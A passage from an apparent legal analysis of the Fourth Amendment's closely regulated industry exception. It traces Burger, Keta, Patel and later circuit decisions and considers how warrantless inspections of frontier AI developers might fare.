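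The majority also held that finding evidence of other crimes does not make a proper inspection illegal. It saw no constitutional problem with police officers conducting inspections, since many states cannot afford specialized inspectors and the federal agents in the liquor and gun cases could also make arrests.

Brennan thought the officers had finished their regulatory work before they copied any vehicle identification numbers. Burger had already admitted that he had no registration and no police book, so he had violated every regulatory requirement that applied to him. No regulation prohibited him from possessing stolen parts. A registered dealer could have lost his registration for having them, but Burger was not registered. Brennan said that some officers could have stayed at the yard while others applied for a criminal warrant.

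Brennan had the better argument on these facts, because the majority could name regulatory goals that the search served but no regulatory penalty that the stolen parts could add. His argument would help few other businesses, though, since most have a license that inspectors' findings could put at risk. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor joined all of his dissent except this part. Brennan also asked whether a state could turn any crime into a regulatory violation and then search for it without probable cause, a harder question that the case did not present.

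*Burger* left some room for owners to argue that an inspection is a pretext. In a footnote, Blackmun considered whether the legislature had passed the law as a cover for gathering criminal evidence, and whether the officers had used a valid law that way in this case. He found no sign of either, but he would have had little reason to check if pretext could never matter. He didn't say how an owner could prove pretext, or whether an officer's private motives would be enough.

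Blackmun contrasted Burger's case with *People v. Pace* (1985), in which officers had searched a salvage yard immediately after coming to suspect criminal activity there. The New York Court of Appeals held that they had not acted for administrative purposes and suppressed the evidence. The officers at Burger's yard had no tip or suspicion beforehand, as Holtzman told the justices. Blackmun called it undisputed that they had acted solely under the inspection law, although Mahler had told the Court that one officer conceded having no administrative purpose.

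A warrantless inspection is therefore easiest to defend in court when it is part of a routine program. If officials already suspect a particular company of a crime, the company has a much stronger argument that they needed a criminal warrant.

### Brennan's bootstrapping objection

Brennan accepted that officials could inspect closely regulated businesses without a warrant under a carefully limited statute, but he objected that New York had hardly regulated vehicle dismantling at all. No rule governed the condition of a dismantler's premises, its equipment, its hours or its methods, whereas the mining law came with elaborate safety standards. He listed other trades that New York City licensed or regulated, including bowling alleys, laundries, locksmiths, coffeehouses and parking lots. If registration and record-keeping were enough, he argued, few businesses would escape the exception, and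 the warrant rule from *See* would have no practical effect.

He added that the inspections could not count as evidence of close regulation, because that would be "obvious bootstrapping." The exception rests on the premise that heavy regulation has already reduced an owner's expectation of privacy. If the power to inspect counts as evidence of close regulation, a legislature can lower that expectation just by passing an inspection law, and then use the lowered expectation to justify that law.

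The majority never directly answered this objection, which applied to some of its own evidence. Blackmun counted the dismantler's duty to make records and inventory available for inspection among the signs of close regulation. He described the 38 other states' laws as similarly extensive regulation, but he introduced them in a footnote as provisions for warrantless inspections. His reply to the American Civil Liberties Union, that owners must have known inspections were coming, also made the inspection clause important to the threshold question. He used the same language from the mining case again under the third criterion, so a clear inspection clause helped New York on both points.

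Still, the majority also relied on registration, fitness checks, record-keeping and the long history of the junk trade, so *Burger* does not establish that an inspection clause alone can make an industry closely regulated. Brennan, dissenting, thought this other evidence too weak, and said the junk trade had never faced more than the same light regulation.

Brennan's other main objection was that the statute left officers too much discretion. The majority said dismantlers would know from the statute that inspections would take place regularly, but the text only required an owner to cooperate when an officer asked. As Brennan pointed out, officers might visit one yard every week and never visit another. Nothing guided their choice, and the state could not explain why they had chosen Burger's yard. The mining law set no maximum number of inspections either, but its fixed schedule made it harder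 to single out one mine.

The majority found it enough to limit inspections to business hours and a defined list of items. Those limits protect an owner once inspectors arrive, but they do little to stop officials from singling out a particular business. The limit on scope also seems to have been weak in practice, since the wheelchair and walker were neither vehicles nor vehicle parts. The Court declined to decide whether the officers had gone too far in searching and seizing them, because the state's highest court had not addressed the issue.

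### New York rejects the test

Five years later, on April 2, 1992, New York's highest court refused to follow *Burger* under the state's own constitution. It decided two cases together by four votes to three. Judge Hancock (1992) wrote *People v. Scott*, which concerned a man growing marijuana on rural land marked with "No Trespassing" signs. Judge Vito Titone wrote the companion opinion, *People v. Keta*, which concerned the junkyard statute.

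State courts must give people at least the protection of the federal Constitution, but they can interpret their own constitutions to give more. Mahler had made a state constitutional argument in Burger's case, but the Court of Appeals chose to decide the case under the Fourth Amendment. He returned to that court representing George Keta, a dismantler in Queens.

Five officers visited Keta's business in February 1988. Unlike Burger, Keta had a license and a police book. The officers checked the numbers on randomly selected parts, found that two parts came from stolen cars, and saw that the book lacked the required entries for them. They later got a warrant and found about 35 more stolen parts.

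The court in *Keta* agreed with most of Brennan's dissent. It held that registration, a fee and record-keeping do not make an industry closely regulated, and that the government must also set detailed standards for matters such as how the business operates and the condition of its premises. The statute also failed as a substitute for a warrant because it set no minimum or maximum number of visits and no method for choosing businesses, and the few rules it imposed left inspectors with almost no regulatory violations to find. Titone gave little weight to the state's interest or to the usefulness of surprise, because the government can always make those arguments when it is fighting crime.

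The decision still allowed the legislature to authorize junkyard inspections with an administrative warrant, or without one if the law made inspections sufficiently certain and regular. The inspections had to be part of a comprehensive regulatory program unrelated to enforcing criminal law, but prosecutors could still use evidence of crimes that inspectors happened to find.

Judge Joseph Bellacosa, writing for the dissenters, objected that the state and federal constitutions used the same words about unreasonable searches. He also cited figures showing that car theft in New York rose 65.4 percent between 1986 and 1990. Titone answered that the rates of particular crimes rise and fall, and that a temporary crisis should not change the meaning of a constitutional right.

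*Keta* is still good law. In *Matter of Owner Operator Ind. Drivers Assn., Inc. v New York State*, Judge Troutman (2023), writing for a unanimous Court of Appeals, applied it to a rule requiring commercial trucks to carry electronic devices that record drivers' hours. The court requires a tradition of pervasive regulation and a law that properly limits the search. It also checks whether the regulation as a whole, or the particular search it authorizes, is a pretext for finding crimes.

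The truckers' rule passed under Burger. Officers could receive the data without entering the truck, and the rule gave them no power to search the cab or the driver. A driver who worked too long could be ordered off the road or fined, so the inspections could uncover real regulatory violations.

Troutman described the first requirement as "a long tradition of pervasive government regulation." That sounds stricter than the federal rule, which does not require an industry's regulation to be old. But the state had regulated truckers' hours for more than 80 years, and the truckers conceded the point, so the court did not have to decide how New York would treat a heavily regulated new industry. *Keta* had emphasized the detail of the rules more than their age.

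Pawnbrokers relied mainly on *Keta* to challenge inspections of their shops, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The New York Appellate Digest's *The Record-Keeping and Inspection Requirements for NYC Pawnbrokers* reports that an intermediate appeals court upheld the inspections under the state constitution.

Businesses also have to invoke the state constitution to benefit from it. In *Matter of Super Smoke N Save LLC* (Corcoran, J., 2026), another intermediate court lifted an order blocking warrantless inspections of licensed hemp shops in New York City. The shops had argued only under the Fourth Amendment, so the court applied *Burger* rather than *Keta*. It held that neither police participation nor the discovery of criminal evidence made an otherwise lawful inspection unconstitutional.

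The shops complained that teams of eight to fifteen armed officers had searched locked safes and basement storage, according to Bloomberg Government's *NYC Sheriff Can Again Conduct Warrantless Hemp Shop Searches* (2026). The court found it too early to rule on how officers carried out particular inspections because the shops had not first used the state's administrative hearings. The shops' lawyer said they would take the case to the Court of Appeals.

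New York's stricter rule also does not bind federal officers. Bellacosa wrote in his 1992 dissent that the marijuana evidence would have been admissible if the FBI had handled the case and federal prosecutors had brought it. A New York law allowing inspections of AI developers would have to satisfy both the state and federal constitutions, while a federal law would have to satisfy only the Fourth Amendment.

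## City of Los Angeles v. Patel and the limits it set

After *Burger*, a legislature could hope that the federal exception would cover almost any licensed trade that had to keep records. The U.S. Supreme Court made that much less likely in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), when it voted five to four to strike down a city law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand. Justice Sonia Sotomayor's majority opinion held that hotels are not closely regulated, and that businesses outside the exception must normally have a chance to object before officials can punish them for refusing an inspection.

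### The guest registers

Los Angeles had since 1899 required hotels to keep a register and show it to the police, according to the city's *Brief for Petitioner*. The penalty was originally a $100 fine and 50 days in jail. By 2015, an operator who refused could face up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine.

Hotels had to record each guest's name and address, any car parked on the premises, the room, the rate, the method of payment, and the times of arrival and departure. Guests who paid cash, arrived without a reservation or took a room for less than 12 hours also had to show identification. Hotels had to keep these records at or near the reception desk for 90 days and show them to "any officer of the Los Angeles Police Department." The ordinance required police to avoid disrupting the business where possible, but it didn't specify which hotels to inspect or how often.

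The city wanted to deter prostitution, drug dealing and human trafficking. It was particularly worried about "parking-meter motels," which rented rooms for as little as $15 an hour and often took cash without filling in the register. The city argued that surprise inspections made owners keep proper records and discouraged criminals from using the rooms.

A group of motel owners and a lodging association sued in 2003. They accepted that the city could make them keep a register, and objected only to showing it to the police without a warrant. Little's *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required* mentions, as background, a claim that police had used the inspections to harass motels owned by Indian Americans. The trial court ruled for the city because it thought the owners had no reasonable expectation of privacy in the registers. In 2013 the Ninth Circuit, the federal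 appeals court for the western states, ruled for the owners.

### Challenging the law as written

The owners brought a facial challenge, which attacks a law as written rather than one particular use of it. Under the strictest standard, a challenger must show that the law is unconstitutional in every application. The city argued that no one could meet this standard for an inspection law, because some inspections will always be legal, such as when the owner consents, the police have a warrant, or there is an emergency.

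The U.S. Supreme Court replied that only searches the law authorizes should count. An officer who has a warrant or the owner's consent doesn't need the ordinance. The Court took this approach from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), in which it struck down a Pennsylvania rule requiring a married woman to notify her husband before an abortion. The rule's defenders said most women would tell their husbands anyway, but the Court considered only the women whom the rule constrained.

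The city also cited *Sibron v. New York* (1968), where the Court had said that judges can decide the validity of a warrantless search only on the facts of the individual case. In *Patel* the Court limited that statement to laws that leave unclear which searches they authorize. A facial challenge to such a law will probably fail, but the law's vagueness also makes it harder to argue that it limits inspectors' discretion.

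Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented and gave five examples of lawful uses of the ordinance. In one, police have a warrant for the register but the operator hides it. In another, an officer looks at a register lying open on the front desk for anyone to read, and the operator snatches it away. Alito would have blocked only the unconstitutional uses of the ordinance and left the rest in force.

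The majority answered that a separate California law already punishes people who obstruct officers. Alito doubted that this law would make an operator say where the register was, as the ordinance did. He was probably right that the ordinance added something there, but its main purpose was to give police access without a warrant. Under his approach, hotel owners would have had to challenge that power one inspection at a time.

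Milligan (2015), in *The Right “to Be Secure”*, points out that a business challenging an inspection law must still show that a search has already happened or is "certainly impending," a standard the Court had reaffirmed in 2013. The motel owners in *Patel* met this standard because the city agreed that police had already inspected their registers. Milligan therefore doubted that the decision would lead courts to strike down many more laws. An AI developer challenging an inspection law would need evidence that inspectors had come or were about to.

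### The right to object first

The Court assumed that the register checks were administrative searches. The owners argued that the real purpose of the checks was criminal investigation, but the majority didn't need to decide that, because it found the ordinance unconstitutional even if the city was right about the purpose.

By default, the Court requires that the target of an administrative search have an opportunity for precompliance review "before a neutral decisionmaker," unless there is consent, an emergency or a similar exception. Los Angeles offered none. Police could arrest an owner on the spot for refusing, even if they had already searched the hotel "10 times a day, every day, for three months" and found nothing. The majority saw an intolerable risk that officers would go beyond what the ordinance allowed, or use it as a pretext to harass owners and guests.

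A city can meet this requirement fairly easily. An officer can fill in a subpoena form at the hotel, and most owners will hand over the register. An owner who objects can file a motion to quash, which asks a neutral decision-maker to cancel the subpoena. An administrative law judge, who hears disputes within a government agency, is neutral enough. If the officer reasonably suspects that the owner will alter the register, the officer can guard it until the hearing, which "ought not take long."

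The Court offered this procedure as an example and said it had never prescribed an exact form of review. It also said little about what police must show when an owner objects. Stanford law professor Robert Weisberg noted that the Court's only hint was that an owner could argue the police had an "illicit" motive. The majority expected few challenges, since judges can quash a subpoena only on limited grounds. It valued the opportunity for review mainly because it "alters the dynamic" between the officer and the hotel and makes harassment less likely.

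Justice Antonin Scalia, who wrote the main dissent, called guarding the register "equal parts 1984 and Alice in Wonderland." He thought seizing a hotel's records was more intrusive than looking through them, and that police at the front desk would upset guests. The majority replied that police can already hold a cell phone while they seek a warrant to search it. That may be a good legal answer, but guarding works better for a book at a reception desk than for records that employees can change from another building.

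Little read the decision as a clear general rule for nearly all government inspection programs. That rule does not help a business within the closely regulated industry exception, however. The Ninth Circuit later explained in *Killgore v. City of South El Monte* (2021) that the *Burger* criteria do not require precompliance review. Los Angeles therefore had a strong reason to argue that hotels belonged in the exception.

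### Why hotels did not qualify

Sotomayor answered that the Court had identified only four closely regulated industries in 45 years, and that listing them was enough to refute the city's argument. She found that nothing inherent in running a hotel posed "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare," whereas mining was hazardous and junkyards gave car thieves a market. She added in a footnote that criminals can misuse almost any business premises, but that hotels are not "intrinsically dangerous."

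The U.S. Supreme Court also found the hotel rules too ordinary to make hotels a closely regulated industry. Hotels needed a license, but so did every business in Los Angeles. They also had to collect taxes, post their rates and meet sanitary standards. A few rules applied to a smaller group of businesses, such as the duty to change bed linen between guests, but the majority did not think such rules gave owners notice to expect regular inspections. It compared the hotel rules to the minimum wage and maximum hours laws in *Barlow's*, which had not made all American businesses closely regulated. If rules like these were enough, it wrote, "it would be hard to imagine a type of business that would not qualify."

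Scalia thought the majority understated how closely cities and states regulate hotels. In one of his best arguments, he pointed out that hotels faced more detailed rules than the junkyard in *Burger*, where requiring a license, a record book and a posted registration number had been enough for the exception to apply. The junkyard rules differed from general business law mainly because they applied only to vehicle dismantlers and similar trades. After *Patel*, a government that wants to use the exception has to show that an industry's rules set it apart from other businesses, and having many rules is not enough if most companies face similar ones.

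The two sides also disagreed about whether history supported warrantless inspections of hotels. The city said that guests had once read hotel registers so freely that doing so became "one of America's most popular indoor sports." Scalia cited a 1788 Massachusetts law that let local officers search public houses every Sabbath without a warrant. The majority answered that most of the old laws required innkeepers to serve travelers and did not subject inns to warrantless searches. Some hotels had let the public read their registers, but this didn't show that the government could demand to see them. The old registers also didn't contain driver's license or credit card numbers.

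Scalia also had evidence from modern law. More than 100 cities and counties had similar register laws, and such laws existed in at least 41 states. In *Burger* the Court had treated laws from 38 other states as evidence that junkyards were closely regulated, and the *Patel* majority never explained why it gave the hotel laws less weight. It may have thought that a law allowing inspections is poor evidence that an industry is regulated closely enough to justify those inspections. Sotomayor remarked that the city "wisely refrains" from arguing that the register ordinance itself made hotels closely regulated. Her remark comes close to accepting Brennan's bootstrapping objection in *Burger*.

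### What Google argued

Google, which was not a party to the case, raised the same objection in a January 2015 friend-of-the-court brief. It said the city was relying mainly on the register ordinance to show that hotels were closely regulated, and called this "entirely circular." By the city's reasoning, any law that authorized warrantless inspections would justify itself.

Google supported the hotels because it also held large amounts of information about its customers. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally have no Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to someone else, such as a bank. The city argued that hotels had little privacy interest in the registers either, because the information was about their guests. Google warned that if neither customers nor companies were protected, the government could order a company to collect information about its customers and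 then inspect that information without a warrant, and nobody would have a right to object. The same reasoning could apply to email, since criminals use email as well as hotels.

Google answered that a company has its own privacy interest in its customer records, because the records are commercially valuable and customers will stop trusting a company that can't protect them. If customers have no right to object, the company's right matters more, because only the company can challenge the search in court. Google also argued that businesses should be able to bring facial challenges to laws that allow such searches, because a law can damage customers' trust before anyone enforces it. It cited a survey taken after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American internet surveillance, in which 26 percent of people said they were shopping and banking less online.

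The brief also argued that regulation should reduce a company's privacy only in matters related to that regulation. Rules about clean bed linen, for example, do not make a guest's name and home address less private. Google said that internet and telecommunications companies also faced broad regulation, and that this did not reduce their users' privacy.

The U.S. Supreme Court cited Google's brief for the point that general business rules cannot be enough to make an industry closely regulated, but it did not adopt the brief's argument that the regulation must relate to the information officials want. If a later court adopted that argument, frontier AI developers, which now include Google, would benefit, because the privacy and consumer protection laws that already apply to them would do little to justify inspecting their training logs. However, much of the brief concerns customer records,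 so its reasoning would protect users' conversations with a chatbot more strongly than a company's own safety tests.

### Surprise and discretion

The majority said that the ordinance would have failed two of the three *Burger* criteria even if hotels had been closely regulated. It assumed that the city had a substantial interest in accurate registers but did not accept that warrantless inspections were necessary.

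The city feared that an owner with time to object would also have time to falsify the register. The Court answered that any agency could make this argument about any record-keeping rule, and that it had rejected the same argument in *Barlow's*. Police could keep an inspection a surprise by getting an ex parte warrant, or they could guard the register until a hearing.

Scalia replied that this would not work in a city with about 2,000 hotels. He argued that police can't know in advance which owners will refuse, so they would have to get an ex parte warrant before every inspection or give dishonest owners time to invent guests. The majority called this a "red herring" because most owners would cooperate. It relied on the city's failure to show that refusals would be common without the ordinance. But the owners most likely to refuse may be the ones with false records, so a low refusal rate doesn't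 fully answer Scalia's concern.

Scalia also accused the majority of adding a new test, under which a warrantless inspection is unnecessary whenever a less intrusive method exists. Police or inspectors could have used ex parte warrants for liquor dealers, gun dealers, mines and junkyards too, yet the Court had upheld warrantless inspection of all four. Scalia argued that, under the new test, *Patel* had "implicitly" overruled those cases. He thought a warrantless search only had to be reasonable, and that the government did not have to prove it had chosen the least restrictive option.

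Scalia was right that the Court had become more demanding. In *Burger* it had ignored Brennan's point that an ex parte warrant could preserve surprise, while in *Patel* it counted the same point against the city. But the majority did not say it was overruling any precedent, and the decisions can be reconciled. A junkyard can sell a stolen engine before an inspector returns, and a subpoena for its paperwork won't recover the engine. *Patel* concerned only records, and the Court had already approved subpoenas for records in a 1984 case about payroll and sales documents. On this reading, the government will usually find it harder to prove that it needs warrantless access to records than to physical goods or working conditions. The *Patel* opinion doesn't draw this distinction, however, so the government cannot assume that courts will adopt it.

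The ordinance also failed as a substitute for a warrant because it gave police too much freedom to decide which hotels to search, and when. The majority contrasted the ordinance with the mining law, which required at least four inspections a year for underground mines, and with New York's junkyard inspections, which were conducted on a "regular basis."

Scalia found this comparison absurd because a minimum of four visits a year does not stop an inspector from coming ten times a day, and "regular" inspections could be just as frequent. He also pointed out that the Los Angeles ordinance was narrower in scope. Police could look only at one register and could not enter any nonpublic part of the hotel, while the statutes in the earlier cases let officials examine storerooms, whole mines and yards full of car parts.

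His criticism is stronger for junkyards than for mines, because the mining law's schedule limited discretion and New York's junkyard law had no schedule. The *Patel* majority described the junkyard law as one that called for regular inspections, which let it demand some limit on the choice of target without admitting that *Burger* had not really required one. A legislature that wants its inspection law to survive would therefore be safer copying the mining law than the junkyard law.

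### Is danger a requirement?

Scalia objected mainly that the majority had misunderstood why the exception exists. In his view, it depends on what people expect when they enter a line of work and "has nothing to do with the risk of harm" an industry poses. He would have courts judge those expectations by how long governments have regulated the industry, how comprehensive the rules are and whether other places have similar ones. He thought hotels qualified on all three points.

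He supported this by listing industries that lower courts had already accepted as closely regulated, including pharmacies, massage parlors, commercial fishing, day care, nursing homes, jewelers, barbershops and rabbit dealers. It is hard to call many of these, or a caterer that serves alcohol, intrinsically dangerous. He gave little weight to the fact that the Supreme Court had recognized only four industries, because the Court chooses which cases to hear. Before *Patel*, it had rejected the exception only once, in *Barlow's*.

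Scalia was right that *Burger* had treated expectations as central to deciding whether an industry is closely regulated, but he went too far in saying that danger was irrelevant. The Court had relied on danger in the mining case, including in its remark about nuclear power. In *Patel*, it relied partly on the relative safety of hotels, an old industry, to hold that they were not closely regulated.

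Some early readers thought the decision had made danger a requirement for the exception. Little wrote that only intrinsically dangerous industries now seemed exempt from precompliance review. Milligan also read the decision as limiting the exception to "inherently dangerous" industries, and thought pharmacies, nursing homes and barbershops might gain protection. He noted that the majority based this limit only on its four earlier cases, with no support from the Fourth Amendment's text or history. The Washington Legal Foundation (2015) thought the narrowness of the exception would probably be the most significant part of the decision, although it questioned whether the four recognized industries posed unique risks.

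The opinion itself supports a weaker reading, in which danger is an important consideration but not a strict requirement. The majority never said that an industry must be dangerous to qualify. After finding that hotels posed no inherent risk, it went on to examine their regulations and said that history was relevant too, which it would have had little reason to do if the lack of danger had settled the matter. It also counted junkyards as risky because they help car thieves, so "danger" here covers more than physical injury. *Patel* will make it harder for a harmless industry to qualify, but nothing in the opinion suggests that danger is enough without close regulation.

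How far Patel's discussion of closely regulated industries binds later courts depends partly on whether it was necessary to the result. The majority called its holding narrow and, in its final statement of that holding, mentioned only the lack of precompliance review. But the city's main defense was that hotels were closely regulated and so had no right to such review. The Court had to reject that defense before it could strike down the ordinance.

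The Court gave two reasons, and either would have been enough: hotels were outside the exception, and the ordinance failed the criteria anyway. Federal courts generally treat alternative grounds for a decision as binding, so the conclusion that hotels are not closely regulated is probably part of the holding, although someone who wants to limit *Patel* could argue that the second reason made it unnecessary. The phrase "intrinsically dangerous" carries less weight because it appears in a footnote answering Scalia. The Court could also have excluded hotels without it, because the rules governing them were too similar to those governing other businesses.

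## How courts since Patel decide which industries qualify

As of spring 2026, the Supreme Court had not revisited which industries qualify, so lower courts have had to decide how much *Patel*'s remarks about danger matter. All of them look at how much regulation an industry faces, but they disagree about whether the industry must also be dangerous and whether an inspection law can itself count as evidence of close regulation.

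### Massage businesses in California

Phillip Killgore had run the Lavender Massage Center in South El Monte, near Los Angeles, since 2013. In August 2017, police investigating prostitution sent in an undercover officer, who said he was propositioned for sex. Police also searched the business with a warrant. Killgore alleged that city officials searched nonpublic areas three times in February 2018, without a warrant or his consent, for violations of his city permit. He faced no criminal charges, but the city revoked the permit, and he sued.

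Killgore lost in the Ninth Circuit in 2021. The court asked how pervasive and regular the regulation of massage was, and how it affected an owner's expectation of privacy. A 2014 California statute set up detailed certification for massage practitioners and limited what they could wear and which parts of the body they could massage. A city ordinance covered lighting, ventilation and when owners could lock their doors. Killgore's permit added 16 conditions on matters such as opening hours, hygiene and advertising. The court called the case a "textbook application" of the closely regulated industry doctrine. It also noted that a state appeals court had reached the same conclusion about massage in 1985, but said that a long history of regulation was important but not necessary.

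The court did not ask whether massage was dangerous. It mentioned prostitution and human trafficking only when applying the *Burger* criteria, as the government's reason for regulating. A danger requirement would have been somewhat hard for the city to meet, because *Patel* had not found hotels risky enough to qualify despite similar concerns.

Killgore argued that *Patel* ruled out the exception for his business. The Ninth Circuit answered that hotels were different because guests have strong privacy rights in their rooms. That distinction is weak because *Patel* was about hotel registers, not rooms. The court's better answer was that other appeals courts had continued to recognize closely regulated industries after *Patel*, including precious metals and commercial trucking. The Ninth Circuit's own list already included commercial fishing, family day care homes, veterinary drugs and the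 transportation of hazardous materials.

The court also counted the ordinance's inspection clause among the signs of heavy regulation. Brennan had objected to this kind of bootstrapping in *Burger*. Counting the clause probably made no difference here, because massage businesses faced so many other rules.

In *Vondra v. City of Billings* (2025), the Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning to Montana in two sentences, saying that the regulation of massage there was pervasive and long-lasting. The decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later courts. The court was much stricter about the wording of the city's ordinance. It struck down a clause that let inspectors look for violations of "any law" within their jurisdiction, because the clause licensed general searches. It also blocked searches of therapists who worked alone from home and upheld a $1 award to one of them. It left the remaining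 inspection rules in place for commercial premises.

### A trade that produces speech

Federal law requires producers of sexually explicit images to check every performer's identification and record names and birth dates, so that they do not use children. Under the inspection rules described in the Third Circuit's *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States of America* (2015), investigators could enter without notice wherever a producer kept these records, but only once every four months unless they reasonably suspected a violation. A producer who refused an inspection could face up to five years in prison.

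That opinion held that the inspections violated the Fourth Amendment. After *Patel* came out a month later, the Third Circuit took up the case again in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Attorney General United States* (2016), and the producers won again. The case note *CA3* reports that the court found neither a long history of regulation nor pervasive regulation. According to Courthouse News, the judges were split, and the majority thought the trade was less heavily regulated than gun dealing or junkyards.

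The Third Circuit had already accepted that protecting children from sexual exploitation was a substantial interest and that the record-keeping rules advanced it. The producers still fell outside the exception, so a serious harm connected with a trade doesn't make up for light regulation of it. The rules dealt with records and labels, whereas California's massage rules governed almost everything that happened on the premises.

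The practical evidence that inspections needed to be unannounced was also weak. The FBI had carried out 29 inspections since 2006 and shut the program down in early 2008. Agents had sometimes given notice, although the regulations prohibited it, and there was no sign that this had spoiled an inspection. Some agents testified that a producer would find it very difficult, if not impossible, to fabricate the records within 24 hours.

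This case differs from the others because photographs and films are speech. The producers could therefore use the First Amendment to challenge the record-keeping rules as well as the searches. The trial court had found that the identification rules made two projects practically impossible because the projects depended on anonymous participants. Courthouse News reports that in 2016 the appeals court sent the case back to the trial judge to consider whether the law was narrowly tailored. A government that inspects an industry that produces speech may therefore have to defend the underlying regulation even if its inspection procedure is sound.

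### Doctors and dog kennels

In *Zadeh v. Robinson* (2019), the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that medicine is not a closely regulated industry. Texas Medical Board investigators had gone to a doctor's office with a subpoena and demanded patient records on the spot. The court reasoned that although doctors need licenses and must follow many rules, there was no tradition of searching their offices without a warrant, and doctors and patients expect medical records to stay private. The investigators did not have to pay damages because earlier decisions had not clearly established that their conduct was unlawful.

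*Zadeh* also set out a four-part test, which the Tenth Circuit adopted in *Johnson v. Smith* (2024). A court considers the history of warrantless inspections in the industry, how extensive and intrusive the regulation is, whether other jurisdictions have similar rules, and whether the industry would threaten public welfare if left unregulated.

Scott Johnson boards and trains bird dogs at the Kansas homestead where he lives with his wife, Harlene Hoyt. State law let inspectors arrive without notice, and the couple had to pay a $200 fee if they didn't make the premises available within 30 minutes. The law treated accepting a kennel license as consent to these visits. The trial court dismissed the couple's lawsuit, but the Tenth Circuit revived it.

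The appeals court first had to decide what the industry was. Kansas wanted to treat all businesses that house animals as one industry, which would have let it rely on the stricter regulation of breeders and pet shops. The court considered boarding and training kennels separately, partly because their customers own the dogs and will go elsewhere if a kennel mistreats them. It cited a 2023 Fifth Circuit decision that separated charter fishing boats from commercial fishing. How a court defines the industry can decide a case, because the owner of an unusual business may not be able to predict much from heavy regulation of the broader industry.

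Kansas had detailed rules for kennels, covering housing, feeding, exercise and veterinary care, and the court counted these in the state's favor. The other evidence was weaker. The court gave little weight to the state's history of inspecting these kennels, which went back only 33 years. It then surveyed other states and found that 34 regulated pet businesses of some kind, 20 regulated boarding or training kennels, and only nine let inspectors make routine visits to those kennels without notice or a warrant. In *Burger*, by comparison, the Supreme Court had cited 38 state laws besides New York's.

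The Tenth Circuit refused to treat the Kansas inspection clause as evidence of close regulation, because the clause would then justify itself. It quoted the Third Circuit, which doubted that the government could lower an industry's expectation of privacy "by simply mandating those inspections," especially in an industry much older than the law. The Tenth Circuit's approach differs most from *Killgore* on this point.

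A legislature that regulates an industry before anyone else would do badly on two of the four factors, since there would be no history of inspections and no similar laws elsewhere. But the Tenth Circuit reasoned that danger can count in the government's favor as well as against it, so a new industry that poses "a substantial new threat," such as nuclear power, could be closely regulated without any history of its own. The court relied on the Supreme Court's remark about nuclear power in the mining case, which shows that judges still take that remark seriously.

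The case went back to Kansas for a trial in May 2025. On June 11, Judge Kathryn Vratil of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas ruled for the couple in *Johnson v. Smith* (2025). Kansas had tried to use the allowance for new industries, citing growth in licensed boarding and training kennels from 189 in March 2022 to 214 in September 2024, as people increasingly treated their pets like children. Vratil answered that the industry had to be new in 1991, when the state began regulating it. On that reading, lawmakers who regulate an industry while it is new are in a better position than those who wait until it is established.

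Kansas also conceded that running a kennel is not inherently dangerous. It argued instead that unregulated kennels could neglect animals and spread disease, but its inspectors did not diagnose animals or test food and water. The state attorney general's office and the livestock commissioner had opposed regulating boarding kennels because they saw no demonstrated need. Vratil thought if concerns like neglect and disease were enough, almost any industry would qualify.

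Kansas also could not justify the inspections by treating the license as consent. A state generally cannot make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for permission to do business, so because the searches were unconstitutional, the consent was invalid. Vratil permanently barred surprise routine inspections of boarding and training kennels. Officials can still inspect a kennel before first licensing it, respond to complaints, or get an administrative warrant.

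### Which courts require danger?

The Tenth Circuit sorted several of the other appeals courts by how they treat danger. The table adds the Third, Ninth and Tenth Circuits.

| Federal appeals court | Role of danger | Trade | Closely regulated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third | Decision rested on the history and extent of regulation | Sexually explicit material | No |
| Fifth | One factor | Medicine; charter fishing | No |
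| Sixth | One factor | Precious metals dealers | Yes |
| Seventh | One factor | Commercial trucking | Yes |
| Eighth | Apparently required | Dump trucks | Yes |
| Ninth | Not part of the test it applied | Massage | Yes |
| Tenth | One of four factors | Boarding and training kennels | Not on the evidence so far in 2024; no after trial |

The evidence that the Eighth Circuit requires a closely regulated industry to be dangerous is weak. In *Calzone v. Olson* (2019), a rancher challenged roadside inspections of his dump truck. The court described a closely regulated industry as one "whose operation poses a clear and significant risk to the public welfare." But it ruled for the state, so it did not have to decide whether a heavily regulated but safe industry would qualify. The Tenth Circuit wrote only that the Eighth "seems" to require danger.

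Most courts that have addressed the question therefore treat danger as one consideration among several, which is also the better reading of *Patel*. How a court classifies danger can matter less than the evidence. The kennels lost their status as a closely regulated industry on three of the four factors, and would probably have lost it even in a court that ignored danger.

For frontier developers the Ninth Circuit matters most, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California. *Killgore* binds the federal trial courts there unless a larger panel of the Ninth Circuit or the Supreme Court overrules it. Its holding covers only California massage establishments, but the court applied a general test. Under that test, a developer could not avoid the exception just by showing that its work is safe, and the government would need to point to "numerous and specific" rules,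 however dangerous it believes the technology to be. In *Richards v. Newsom* (2026), a more recent published Ninth Circuit decision, gun owners' groups and a shooting range challenged California's rules for gun dealers, a trade already within the exception.

Other circuits could still matter because a company might challenge a federal inspection law there. A data center in Texas, for example, is in the Fifth Circuit, where courts would consider both the industry's history of inspections and its danger.

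### A newly legal industry

New York legalized marijuana sales in 2021, and its cannabis litigation shows how little time an industry may need to become closely regulated. The licensed hemp shops that lost on appeal in 2026 sell products with very little of the intoxicating chemical in marijuana. They had won in the New York Supreme Court, Albany County, which is a trial court. Justice Thomas Marcelle ruled for them on their request for an injunction on January 13, 2025, in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd* (2025).

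Marcelle acknowledged that close regulation has no clear test, but held "without hesitation" that hemp and marijuana sales qualified. He reasoned that intoxicants and health products are typical examples of closely regulated trades. He cited *Patel*, but the four industries the majority listed there include liquor and no health products. He did not discuss how long New York had regulated legal cannabis or how many rules it had made.

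The searches failed instead because inspectors had too much discretion. Marcelle found that the statute did not limit when the state cannabis agency could search, what it could search or how. He also objected that officials or the armed officers with them had switched off security cameras, and that sheriff's deputies had poured one shop's products down a toilet without testing them. He blocked warrantless searches of the shops but allowed reasonable inspections of the sales floor by no more than two inspectors, normally unarmed.

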